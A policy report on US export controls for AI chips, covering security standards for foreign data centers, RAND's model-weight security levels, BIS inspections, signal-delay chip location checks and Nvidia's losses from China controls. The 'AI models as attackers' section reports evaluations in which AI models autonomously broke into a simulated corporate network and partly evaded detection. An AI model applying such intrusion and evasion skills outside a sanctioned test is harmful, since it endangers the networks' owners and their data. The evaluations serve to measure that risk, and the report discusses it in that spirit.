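The hackers had a digital key that Microsoft created in 2016 to sign the electronic passes for consumer email accounts. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in 2021 but did not, and a software flaw caused its systems to accept passes forged with the key for government accounts too. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of federal officials and outside experts, concluded in 2024 that the breach was preventable. Microsoft still did not know at that point how the hackers had obtained the key.

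Certification did not prevent any of this. Assessors review procedures and examine samples, and the consumer system was probably outside the part of Microsoft's business they assessed. But detailed activity logging, which FedRAMP High requires, did help. The State Department discovered the breach from unusual entries in logs that it had paid extra to receive.

Nobody counts the attacks that certification stops, so a list of breaches makes certification look less effective than it is. In 2024, thieves used stolen passwords to enter accounts that as many as 165 organizations held with Snowflake, a data-storage company. The accounts they entered did not require a second form of identification. Requiring one is a basic FedRAMP control and would probably have stopped most of the thefts.

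### RAND's five security levels

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, proposed a scale for the security of model weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). They identified 38 distinct ways to steal weights and estimated which kinds of attackers could manage each one, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. Each level describes the strongest attacker that a site could probably stop:

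| Level | Attacker | Rough budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | $1,000 |
| SL2 | A skilled individual looking for easy targets | $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal gang or an insider | $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state's cyber agency on a routine operation | $10 million |
| SL5 | One of the most capable states, treating the site as a top priority | $1 billion |

A foreign data center that followed the whole 2025 list would probably have been around SL3, with some features of SL4. This is an estimate, because nobody publishes ratings for commercial data centers. It suggests that the list was too weak for BIS's main goal of keeping the best weights from China, whose agencies can mount operations at the top two levels.

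Current best practice among the leading developers also falls short of SL5, the top level, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. In later work on protecting research ideas, RAND wrote that most of these developers might already be taking measures like those at the lower levels, though outsiders cannot check this.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a possible design for an SL5 site that runs finished models. The site would be purpose-built and split into strictly separated parts, with hardware that lets data flow in only one direction between some of them. An operator cannot add most of this to an existing building in a few months, so if BIS required SL5 today, it would in effect forbid companies from keeping their best models' weights abroad.

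### AI models as attackers

RAND measured attackers partly by their money and staff, and AI has since made skilled attacks much cheaper. In December 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that the two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help. The network had stronger security than an earlier one and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

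*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per success. At that price, the $10,000 budget that RAND assigned to an SL2 attacker would pay for about 60 attempts.

The conditions favored the models, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally limit help with hacking. The network had automated defenses but no security staff watching it. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute intended, though the models had no passwords. The network was smaller than most corporate ones and had no cloud systems, so it did not closely resemble a large AI data center.

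A site with guards and a security team on duty might have caught the intruder. Irregular's September tests support that view. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in only 52 percent of tasks that involved evading detection, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets (*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*).

Still, the 2025 list's monthly scans and yearly assessments look slow given the British result, because an attacker who needs less than a day can exploit a weakness long before the next scan. If the staff of the security operations center on the list really watch the network around the clock, the center probably protects against such an attacker better than most of the documents an assessor reads.

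### Security at American data centers

No general American rule requires a private data center in the United States to meet FedRAMP High before it can house AI chips. The big American cloud companies have FedRAMP High authorizations for services they sell to the government, but those authorizations do not necessarily cover the clusters that AI companies use to train their models. Most commercial data centers in the United States did not meet the standard, as Oracle's Ken Glueck complained.

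In 2025, Gladstone AI, an American company that advises the government on AI risks, examined security inside leading AI laboratories and their data centers. War on the Rocks (2025) reports that the company found ways to disable a data center for less than $20,000, as well as Chinese-made parts that could give attackers access. Gladstone had unusual access to these sites but published few details that others could check. Its findings are good evidence that serious weaknesses exist, but weaker evidence of how common they are.

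BIS was therefore asking more of foreign operators than American law requires of domestic ones. That can be reasonable, because a foreign site has risks that a site in Texas does not. But the difference limits how much the standards can protect model weights. If a developer keeps copies of a model in both Abu Dhabi and Virginia, a thief needs only one of them and will try the easier site.

### BIS's inspectors

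Before BIS grants a license, an officer can visit the buyer to check that it is genuine. After delivery, an officer can visit to confirm that the goods are there and that the buyer is using them as declared. If the buyer refuses access or the officer cannot find the goods, BIS records the result as "unverified".

In the 2025 fiscal year, BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries, all but 54 of them after delivery. Export control officers stationed abroad did about 88 percent of them. There were 12 such officers in June 2025, according to Axios (2025), or about 135 checks per officer for the year. An officer who makes two or three visits a week can count servers and compare serial numbers but cannot also test 400 security controls.

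BIS has more staff than it used to, but Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told Congress in July that its existing resources were "spread too thin". He asked for an increase from 299 enforcement positions to 669, and from 25 enforcement officials overseas to 65. Malaysia alone has 117 approved data center projects. At the 2025 pace, visiting each once a year would take most of one officer's time. If each visit took a week instead of a few hours, Malaysia would need two or three officers.

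Some of the trouble comes from poor management. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) covers 642 checks that BIS selected in mainland China and Hong Kong from 2020 through 2024. BIS never carried out 23 of them and left another 76 open past its own deadlines, half of those for more than a year. Managers learned of the backlog from the auditors. In 13 cases, BIS staff failed to put a Chinese company with an unsatisfactory result on a watch list.

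The 642 checks covered about one in every 14,600 exports, but most exports are ordinary goods that nobody needs to inspect. The 23 missed visits are more worrying because BIS had chosen those shipments for checks.

GAO found that BIS's funded positions rose from 403 in 2013 to 585 in 2024. In a July 2026 letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote that the Commerce Department as a whole had since lost roughly 20 percent of its staff. She also blamed BIS's current leaders for average license processing times of 62 days, up from 38 in 2023. BIS reported an average of 60 days for 2024, so most of the increase came before those leaders took over.

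BIS penalties for violations rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. Large fines give American suppliers a good reason to check their customers, but they have less effect on a foreign operator with no assets in the United States.

### Outside auditors

The 2025 list required accredited assessors, who could have done the technical work that BIS's officers cannot do. BIS could then have used its own visits to count chips and question managers about customers.

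Operators normally choose and pay their assessors, who may be lenient to keep the client. An annual assessment also describes the site only as it was during the visit, so an operator that moves servers or takes on a new tenant the next month can still show a valid certificate. BIS could reduce both problems by assigning the assessors itself and sending some of them back without notice. The 2025 list did not require either.

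### Locating a chip by signal delay

A cheaper way to watch for smuggling is the signal-delay check that BIS suggested in 2025. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends a message to the chip. The chip signs a reply with a secret key that identifies it, and the landmark measures how long the reply takes. At the speed of light in optical fiber, that gives:

maximum distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × 200 kilometers per millisecond

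If a reply reaches a landmark in Singapore in 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometers away. It could be in Johor, but not in China, since even Hainan, China's southern island province, is nearly 2,000 kilometers from Singapore. The same reply to a landmark in Almaty would not rule out China, because the Chinese city of Yining is only about 350 kilometers away.

The true distance is usually much shorter than the maximum, because cables take detours and network equipment adds delay. A chip 25 kilometers from the landmark might take 2 milliseconds to reply, which shows only that it is within 200 kilometers. Signals travel about 50 percent faster through air than through glass, so a regulator who wanted certainty would use 300 kilometers per millisecond. That raises the maximum distance for a 5-millisecond reply to 750 kilometers.

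Several landmarks together give a better estimate. In published research, the median error has been under 100 kilometers. That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not always Johor from Singapore, which are about a kilometer apart across a strait.

The method is hard to fool because a smuggler can slow a chip's reply but cannot make it travel faster than light. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, says the method would be harder to fake than GPS. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) adds that extra delay widens the area where the chip might be, which looks suspicious in itself. Engineers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia H100s. Its main weakness is that a smuggler could extract the key from a chip in Shenzhen and use it to have an ordinary computer in Johor answer in the chip's place.

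IAPS estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". CSET recommends combining signal checks with physical inspections, and inspectors are expensive. It also recommends that one organization keep a record of where every chip should be, so that chips are not lost track of when they change hands. CSET concludes that the system would produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but that its shortcomings have received too little attention.

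A chip that stops replying gives investigators a lead, but often a poor one. The chip may be in China, or it may be broken, in storage or disconnected from the internet for good security reasons. If 1 percent of a million chips stopped replying in a given month, BIS would have to account for 10,000 chips. A former BIS agent told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that false alarms would waste investigators' time and that more money for visits and paperwork checks would do more good. His concern is reasonable for single chips, but 500 chips that stopped replying at the same time and address would be an excellent reason for a visit.

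### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's objections

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require advanced AI chips to have a security mechanism before export. Sellers would also have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. In November 2026, senators were considering the bill and two other chip bills for the annual defense act, according to a summary of an MIT Technology Review article in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

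As drafted, the bill would let companies verify locations through signal checks, inspections or their own attestations. If BIS accepted attestations alone, the bill would be much weaker, because a smuggler's customer would sign a false one.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. He has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. But on December 1, Nvidia said it would require cloud providers outside the United States that specialize in AI computing to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies the identity and location of its products for BIS audits (IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026)). That announcement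 makes it hard to argue that the idea is infeasible, though Nvidia's tool may be easier to evade than the signal checks CSET recommends.

Nvidia has also objected on security grounds, with the slogan "no backdoors, no kill switches, no spyware". The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law similarly argues that a built-in location feature would give hackers a new way into the systems that run on the chips. Supporters reply that the chips already send out data on their temperature and power use, so a location check adds little risk (Center for AI Safety Action Fund). Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* notes that the delay method does not reveal an exact address or expose the data on the chip.

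The replies are convincing for a feature that only signs a message. Any new software can have bugs, but this would be a small addition to software that customers already trust. A kill switch would be riskier, because it would let someone disable the chip remotely, and an attacker who gained control of it could shut down a hospital's servers. The bill's location checks do not need a kill switch, but Foster told the magazine that he plans a stricter bill that would require a license to operate advanced chips, so Nvidia has some reason to worry about later legislation.

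### The case for and against matching standards

The best argument for requiring American standards abroad is that everyone would know what a foreign data center has to do. An operator in Almaty could design the building correctly the first time, and BIS could compare it with one in Jakarta. The secret terms in the Gulf allow neither. The United States also has the most leverage before the chips arrive, when a buyer will accept staff screening and inspections that it would refuse afterward. And the conditions give BIS information, such as customer lists, that it could not otherwise demand.

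Critics can answer that operators will produce paperwork rather than security. A company can work hard to document its controls while its staff ignore the alarms. A certificate may also make officials less careful about a site whose main weakness is its owner or government. Many operators already undergo audits for their banks, insurers and national regulators, and a large data center in Singapore will soon need a local security license as well.

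Duplicate audits are the easiest of these problems to fix. BIS could accept evidence from existing audits where the requirements overlap and send an assessor only to check the rest. False assurance is more serious. In the Microsoft breach, for example, a competent company with a certified service had kept an old key in use, and its certification had not revealed the mistake.

On this evidence, required standards probably make a foreign data center more secure, mainly against criminals, careless employees and simple smuggling. They protect model weights less well against a determined state, and they offer little protection against front companies or the host government. The gains also depend on inspections, and BIS has struggled to complete the ones it already schedules. BIS would probably improve security more by posting another 40 officers overseas than by adding 40 more controls.

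BIS could also get more from the same effort by setting different requirements for different sites. A data center that stores the weights of a leading closed model needs the strictest measures, and perhaps should not exist in some countries. For a data center that runs a bank's fraud detection, a reliable chip count and an honest list of large customers would address most of what BIS fears, at a small fraction of the cost of FedRAMP High.

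## Whether controls and security conditions cost American companies markets

Opponents of the controls say that they cause American companies to lose markets. A ban stops a sale altogether, while a security condition or a slow license delays a permitted sale or makes it more expensive. A customer who is free to buy may also choose another supplier because the United States could cut off access later. Most published figures concern banned sales to China, so they are little help in predicting, for example, what a Malaysian data center would do if it had to hand over its customer list.

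### Nvidia's revenue from China

Nvidia sells most of the advanced chips and publishes its revenue by region. The annual figures below come from its annual report, as reproduced in edgar.tools' *Segment Information*, and the half-year figures come from a quarterly filing (Nvidia, 2026).

| Period | China, including Hong Kong | All other customers | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2024 | $12.3 billion | $48.6 billion | 20% |
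| Year to January 2025 | $25.0 billion | $105.4 billion | 19% |
| Year to January 2026 | $19.7 billion | $196.3 billion | 9% |
| Six months to July 2026 | $12.4 billion | $165.4 billion | 7% |

Nvidia's Chinese revenue doubled in the first full year after BIS tightened its rules in October 2023, because the company could still sell weaker chips there. Chinese revenue fell by a fifth the following year, while sales elsewhere nearly doubled. The table has no figures from before the controls, since its first year began almost four months after they were first imposed in October 2022. It also shows China's share of Nvidia's sales, not Nvidia's share of the Chinese market.

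In late 2025 Nvidia began assigning revenue to the country where its direct customer is headquartered instead of the country it ships to, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). Chips that a Taiwanese server maker buys for a data center in Jakarta therefore count as Taiwanese revenue, and chips that a Chinese manufacturer buys for servers it will sell in Europe count as Chinese revenue.

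This makes the Chinese total a poor measure of how many AI chips reached China. In the quarter ending July 26, 2026, Nvidia reported $7.9 billion in revenue from Chinese customers. Hopper chips (the family that includes the H200) shipped to China brought in less than 1 percent of its data center revenue, or under $0.9 billion. The other $7 billion came from other products, which Nvidia did not break down.

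The method also attributes some Chinese demand to other countries. Megaspeed's supplier Aivres is a California company, so any chips it bought directly from Nvidia for Megaspeed's orders would count as American sales, even if Alibaba rented them. Nvidia therefore made up for some of its lost Chinese sales with sales recorded in other countries. The November 2026 rule on remote access puts those sales at risk too.

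### The ban on the H20 and its aftermath

The clearest evidence of an immediate loss is the fall in Nvidia's revenue from Chinese customers after April 9, 2025, when the US government told the company that it needed a license to sell the H20, the weaker chip it had designed for China. Nvidia (2025) reported $4.6 billion in H20 sales for that quarter. Its revenue from Chinese customers fell from $9.7 billion that quarter to $4.0 billion in the next. If H20 sales stopped completely, their loss explains about four-fifths of the drop.

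Nvidia also took a $4.5 billion charge for H20s it had already made or ordered. Without the ban, its adjusted gross margin would have been 71.3 percent instead of 61 percent, according to The Decoder. The charge was partly due to the suddenness of the ban, which left Nvidia with stock it could not sell to anyone else. A few months' notice would have reduced the charge, but many of the chips would then have gone to China, which the government wanted to prevent.

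In August 2025, the government licensed some H20 sales again. That month, Nvidia warned investors that it might still be "effectively foreclosed" from China's data center market if it could not design a competitive chip that Washington would approve, as Fortune (2025) reported. Despite the licenses, H20 sales were only about $50 million in the quarter ending in October 2025. VectorShift, in a summary of Nvidia's earnings call, attributes the missing orders to geopolitical issues and growing competition in China.

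The H200 followed a similar course in 2026. BIS approved hundreds of thousands of chips, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the official records were marked "Approved, not shipped". Nvidia took a further charge of $0.4 billion for H200 inventory and orders, and said that the Chinese government's restrictions had kept it from selling all the chips it had licenses for.

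So American law explains the collapse of H20 sales in the spring of 2025 and the absence of Nvidia's newest chips from China, but it doesn't explain most of the missing H200 sales. Critics can reply that Beijing restricts imports because American bans made it unwilling to depend on American suppliers. The bans probably did strengthen that policy, but Chinese officials also want a domestic chip industry for its own sake. Nobody can know how many Nvidia chips they would have let in without the American restrictions.

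### What a lost sale costs during a shortage

A company that can't make enough chips to meet demand loses little revenue when its government bars sales to some customers, and Nvidia has been in roughly that position. *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast* (Gerut, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company forecast 70 percent revenue growth for its next fiscal year and said demand was growing at 100 percent. In the quarter ending in October, Nvidia's data center revenue was $107.6 billion, up 110 percent from a year earlier. Its licensed sales to China were $2.4 billion, or about 2 percent of that revenue.

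Suppose Nvidia can make a million chips, buyers outside China want 1.2 million, and Chinese buyers want 300,000. Nvidia will sell all million chips with or without a ban on sales to China. If it could make 1.4 million, it would lose 200,000 sales to the ban. Nvidia's losses from a ban can therefore rise from nothing to billions of dollars in a year if its supply outgrows demand outside China.

Nvidia is preparing for much higher output. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October, according to its July filing and secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). If demand elsewhere slowed after it made these commitments, the loss of Chinese customers would hurt Nvidia far more than it does now.

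Even during the shortage, Nvidia may not have another buyer ready to pay for every chip it is barred from exporting. Nvidia said in its July filing that many AI companies lacked the financing, land or power to install its products. In August it agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion in lease and power payments for an Ohio campus that OpenAI will use. It had also committed $36 billion to rent capacity from cloud partners, who can sell that capacity to other customers instead. Because Nvidia takes on such risks to help customers buy its products, it would value a customer like Alibaba, which can pay billions in advance.

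Some opponents of the controls argue that lost sales leave American companies with less money for research. Nvidia's research and development spending rose 62 percent in the first half of its 2027 fiscal year, so the controls have not left it short of research money. That spending might have grown faster with full access to China, and the controls could do more harm to a smaller company with fewer other customers.

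### Estimates of the loss

The best-known estimate comes from Jensen Huang, who said in November 2025 that China would be worth about $50 billion a year to Nvidia if it could sell more competitive data center chips there. The estimate assumes that Washington and Beijing would both allow those sales and that Chinese companies would prefer Nvidia's chips to domestic ones. Huang also had an obvious interest in giving a high number. The $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the quarter ending in October 2026 was about a fifth of the pace he described, although the H200 was not the best chip Nvidia could have offered.

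The revenue table allows a rough check. If Nvidia's Chinese revenue had grown as fast as the rest of its business in the year to January 2026, it would have been:

25.0 × (196.3 ÷ 105.4) ≈ $46.6 billion

That is about $27 billion more than Nvidia actually received, a shortfall equal to 12 percent of its total revenue that year. American controls probably cost Nvidia less than this. The shortfall is a better measure of lost demand than of lost revenue, because chips were scarce and Nvidia would have had to take many of them from other customers. Chinese policy and competition also caused some of the shortfall.

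There is less evidence about controls that affect the whole world. Nobody could test Ken Glueck's forecast of an 80 percent smaller market, because BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) reports that Nvidia's shares fell 1.7 percent and AMD's fell 2 percent on March 5, 2026, after journalists reported on the draft worldwide licensing scheme. If investors thought the scheme had a one-in-four chance of taking effect, Nvidia's fall implies that they expected it to cost about 7 percent of the company's value, which is a large sum but far below Glueck's forecast. This is weak evidence, because a single day's trading also reflects other news.

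These figures count only chip sellers' losses. Blocking a sale can help other American companies, because a Chinese developer with fewer chips is a weaker competitor. Fudan University cites Maxwell Roberts of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, who argued that selling advanced chips to China could erode the global market share of American products. For example, Alibaba could use H200s to run models for customers in Brazil who would otherwise pay Microsoft or OpenAI. The amount of business that the controls protect this way is unknown, but estimates that omit it overstate the cost to American companies as a group.

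### Late licenses and expensive conditions

The 62-day average wait that Senator Elizabeth Warren reported covers licenses for all kinds of goods, so it may not be typical of AI chips. Still, it gives an idea of what a delay costs. At a rental price of $2 an hour, a chip that sits idle for 62 days loses:

62 × 24 × $2 ≈ $3,000

That is about a tenth of the price of a $30,000 chip. The data center would lose about $15 million in rent on an order of 5,000 chips. But it loses nothing if the building is unfinished or Nvidia could not have delivered sooner. The shortage currently hides much of the cost of both slow licensing and bans.

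In August 2026 the US-China Business Council, which represents American companies that do business in China, published a survey of its members about license delays. According to Imran Khalid's opinion article *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (2026), many members reported long waits, and 82 percent of those companies said a Chinese or other non-American supplier was ready to provide the products they were waiting to sell.

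That result should seriously concern makers of ordinary industrial goods, but it is weaker evidence about AI chips because the survey covered many kinds of products and only sales to China. Companies waiting for licenses also have a reason to emphasize the threat from competitors, and a competitor that could take an order may not have taken it. The share of delayed orders that customers canceled would be a better measure of lost markets.

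Under the Gulf agreements, G42 and Humain waited six months for their approvals, and both wanted more American chips afterward. They had strong reasons to wait, because no other supplier could offer the same quality in such quantities. A hospital that needs 16 chips might give up sooner, or rent from an American cloud company.

Conditions can also directly reduce the seller's income. Nvidia said its customers had not absorbed any of the 25 percent tariff on chips bound for China. If customs officials valued the chips at their sale price, the tariff on $2.4 billion of sales would be about $600 million. At its usual gross margin of 75 percent, Nvidia would still keep about half the sale price after production costs and the tariff. A less profitable supplier might decide that the sales were not worth making.

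Compliance costs are harder to measure. Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, says that Commerce is emphasizing enforcement while engaging less with industry, which adds to the burden on exporters. Investigating a buyer's owners costs about the same for a $500,000 order as for a $500 million one, so the cost per chip is likely to be highest on small sales. Even small orders in five countries now need a license, so sellers may decide to turn away some of those customers.

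### Chinese chips, clouds and models as substitutes

Customers can leave American suppliers only if someone else can serve them. Fortune reported that on one day in August 2025, shares in the Chinese chip designer Cambricon rose 15.7 percent and those of Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation, China's leading chip manufacturer, rose 10.4 percent. These gains reflect investors' high hopes for future sales, but they do not show that Chinese companies can now deliver chips to a buyer in, say, Kazakhstan.

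Prices in China are a better guide to current supply. H200 servers there tripled in price within a year, which probably would not have happened if Huawei and its Chinese competitors had been making enough chips of similar quality. This suggests that Chinese makers had few advanced chips to spare for foreign customers, who would have to compete for them with Alibaba and ByteDance. The Chinese government could still send some abroad to win political influence, but it would have to take them from companies at home.

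Chinese cloud companies can expand abroad without Chinese chips. Alibaba's deals with Megaspeed were for Nvidia equipment, though Alibaba may have wanted it for its own models rather than for cloud customers. Expansion with Nvidia equipment helps Nvidia and hurts American cloud companies. The November rule instead hurts Nvidia and helps American cloud companies, because it restricts Alibaba's rentals and exempts American companies from the five-country license requirement.

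Chinese AI models are a more immediate alternative because anyone can download many of them without waiting for manufacturing. In 2025 Transsion, the largest seller of smartphones in Africa, built models from DeepSeek and Alibaba into its phones. America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* claims that over 40 percent of the continent's smartphone users now use Chinese models by default. That figure doesn't show how many people actually use the models, and many older phones may not have them. Transsion's choice is still a setback for American model developers, but chip controls don't explain it well, because the company could have chosen an American model without a chip license.

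American companies can lose a customer for AI models and still sell that customer chips. A hospital in São Paulo, for example, can run Alibaba's Qwen on Nvidia servers. In its July filing, Nvidia said that open models encourage people to use its products worldwide but could reduce demand if developers ran them mainly on competitors' hardware. Nvidia could lose foreign customers if Chinese developers adapted their models to Huawei chips first and offered the two together abroad.

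### Whether customers are already leaving

Nvidia's results so far show no sign of the large shift to Chinese suppliers that Microsoft warned of in 2025. In the quarter ending in October 2026, its revenue from smaller cloud companies, industry and other enterprises was $47.5 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier. Nvidia had attributed earlier growth in this group partly to "sovereign customers", meaning governments and national AI projects, the buyers most likely to worry about depending on the United States.

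However, these results come from before the November rule, and a small loss would not show up in Nvidia's regional figures. In the July quarter, only 1.3 percent of its revenue came from direct customers headquartered outside the United States, Taiwan and China. Buyers in Poland or Malaysia mostly get their chips through server makers and cloud companies based elsewhere. If a Polish company stopped buying American technology, a customer in Texas could buy those chips instead, and Nvidia's total revenue would stay the same.

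The effects could also take years to appear. The America First Policy Institute cites two competing standards for mobile phones. It considers the American one technically better, but the European one won because more companies adopted it, and it had more than 90 percent of the market by 2014. A country that trains its engineers on Huawei's software today may keep buying Huawei chips in the 2030s. This effect currently helps Nvidia, whose software most AI developers already use. The argument against the controls would be stronger if Chinese companies could supply enough chips for buyers to switch.

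### Security as a selling point

Supporters of the controls argue that strict security can attract customers. That depends on whom a measure protects. A bank benefits from encryption, staff screening and guards because they keep its data safe. It gains much less from tracking the chips' location or reporting its computing use to BIS, because these measures mainly protect the United States against diversion.

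A Fudan University article argues that requiring cloud companies to report on their customers can drive those customers away. Under the draft rule of early 2026, it says, a company that refused to disclose its customers would probably have lost access to chips, while one that complied would have risked losing its customers' trust. The article treats some reported features of an unpublished draft as settled, but the dilemma is real. A drug company may not want a foreign government to know how much computing it buys or what the computing is for. BIS could reduce the problem by asking cloud companies to identify only their largest customers, without details of their work.

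Supporters usually cite the UAE as an example of security conditions and sales going together. G42's break with Huawei shows that it was willing to accept the conditions to get the best chips, but not that it preferred American suppliers because the conditions made them safer. None of the Gulf or Southeast Asian buyers described earlier is known to have chosen an American supplier for that reason.

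French public bodies that use SecNumCloud services are the clearest examples of buyers choosing a supplier for its security, but their government defines security to include protection from American courts. American suppliers might win more such customers by letting them hold their own encryption keys and by using local operators, as Google did with Thales, but both measures would make it harder for the American government to see who is using the chips.
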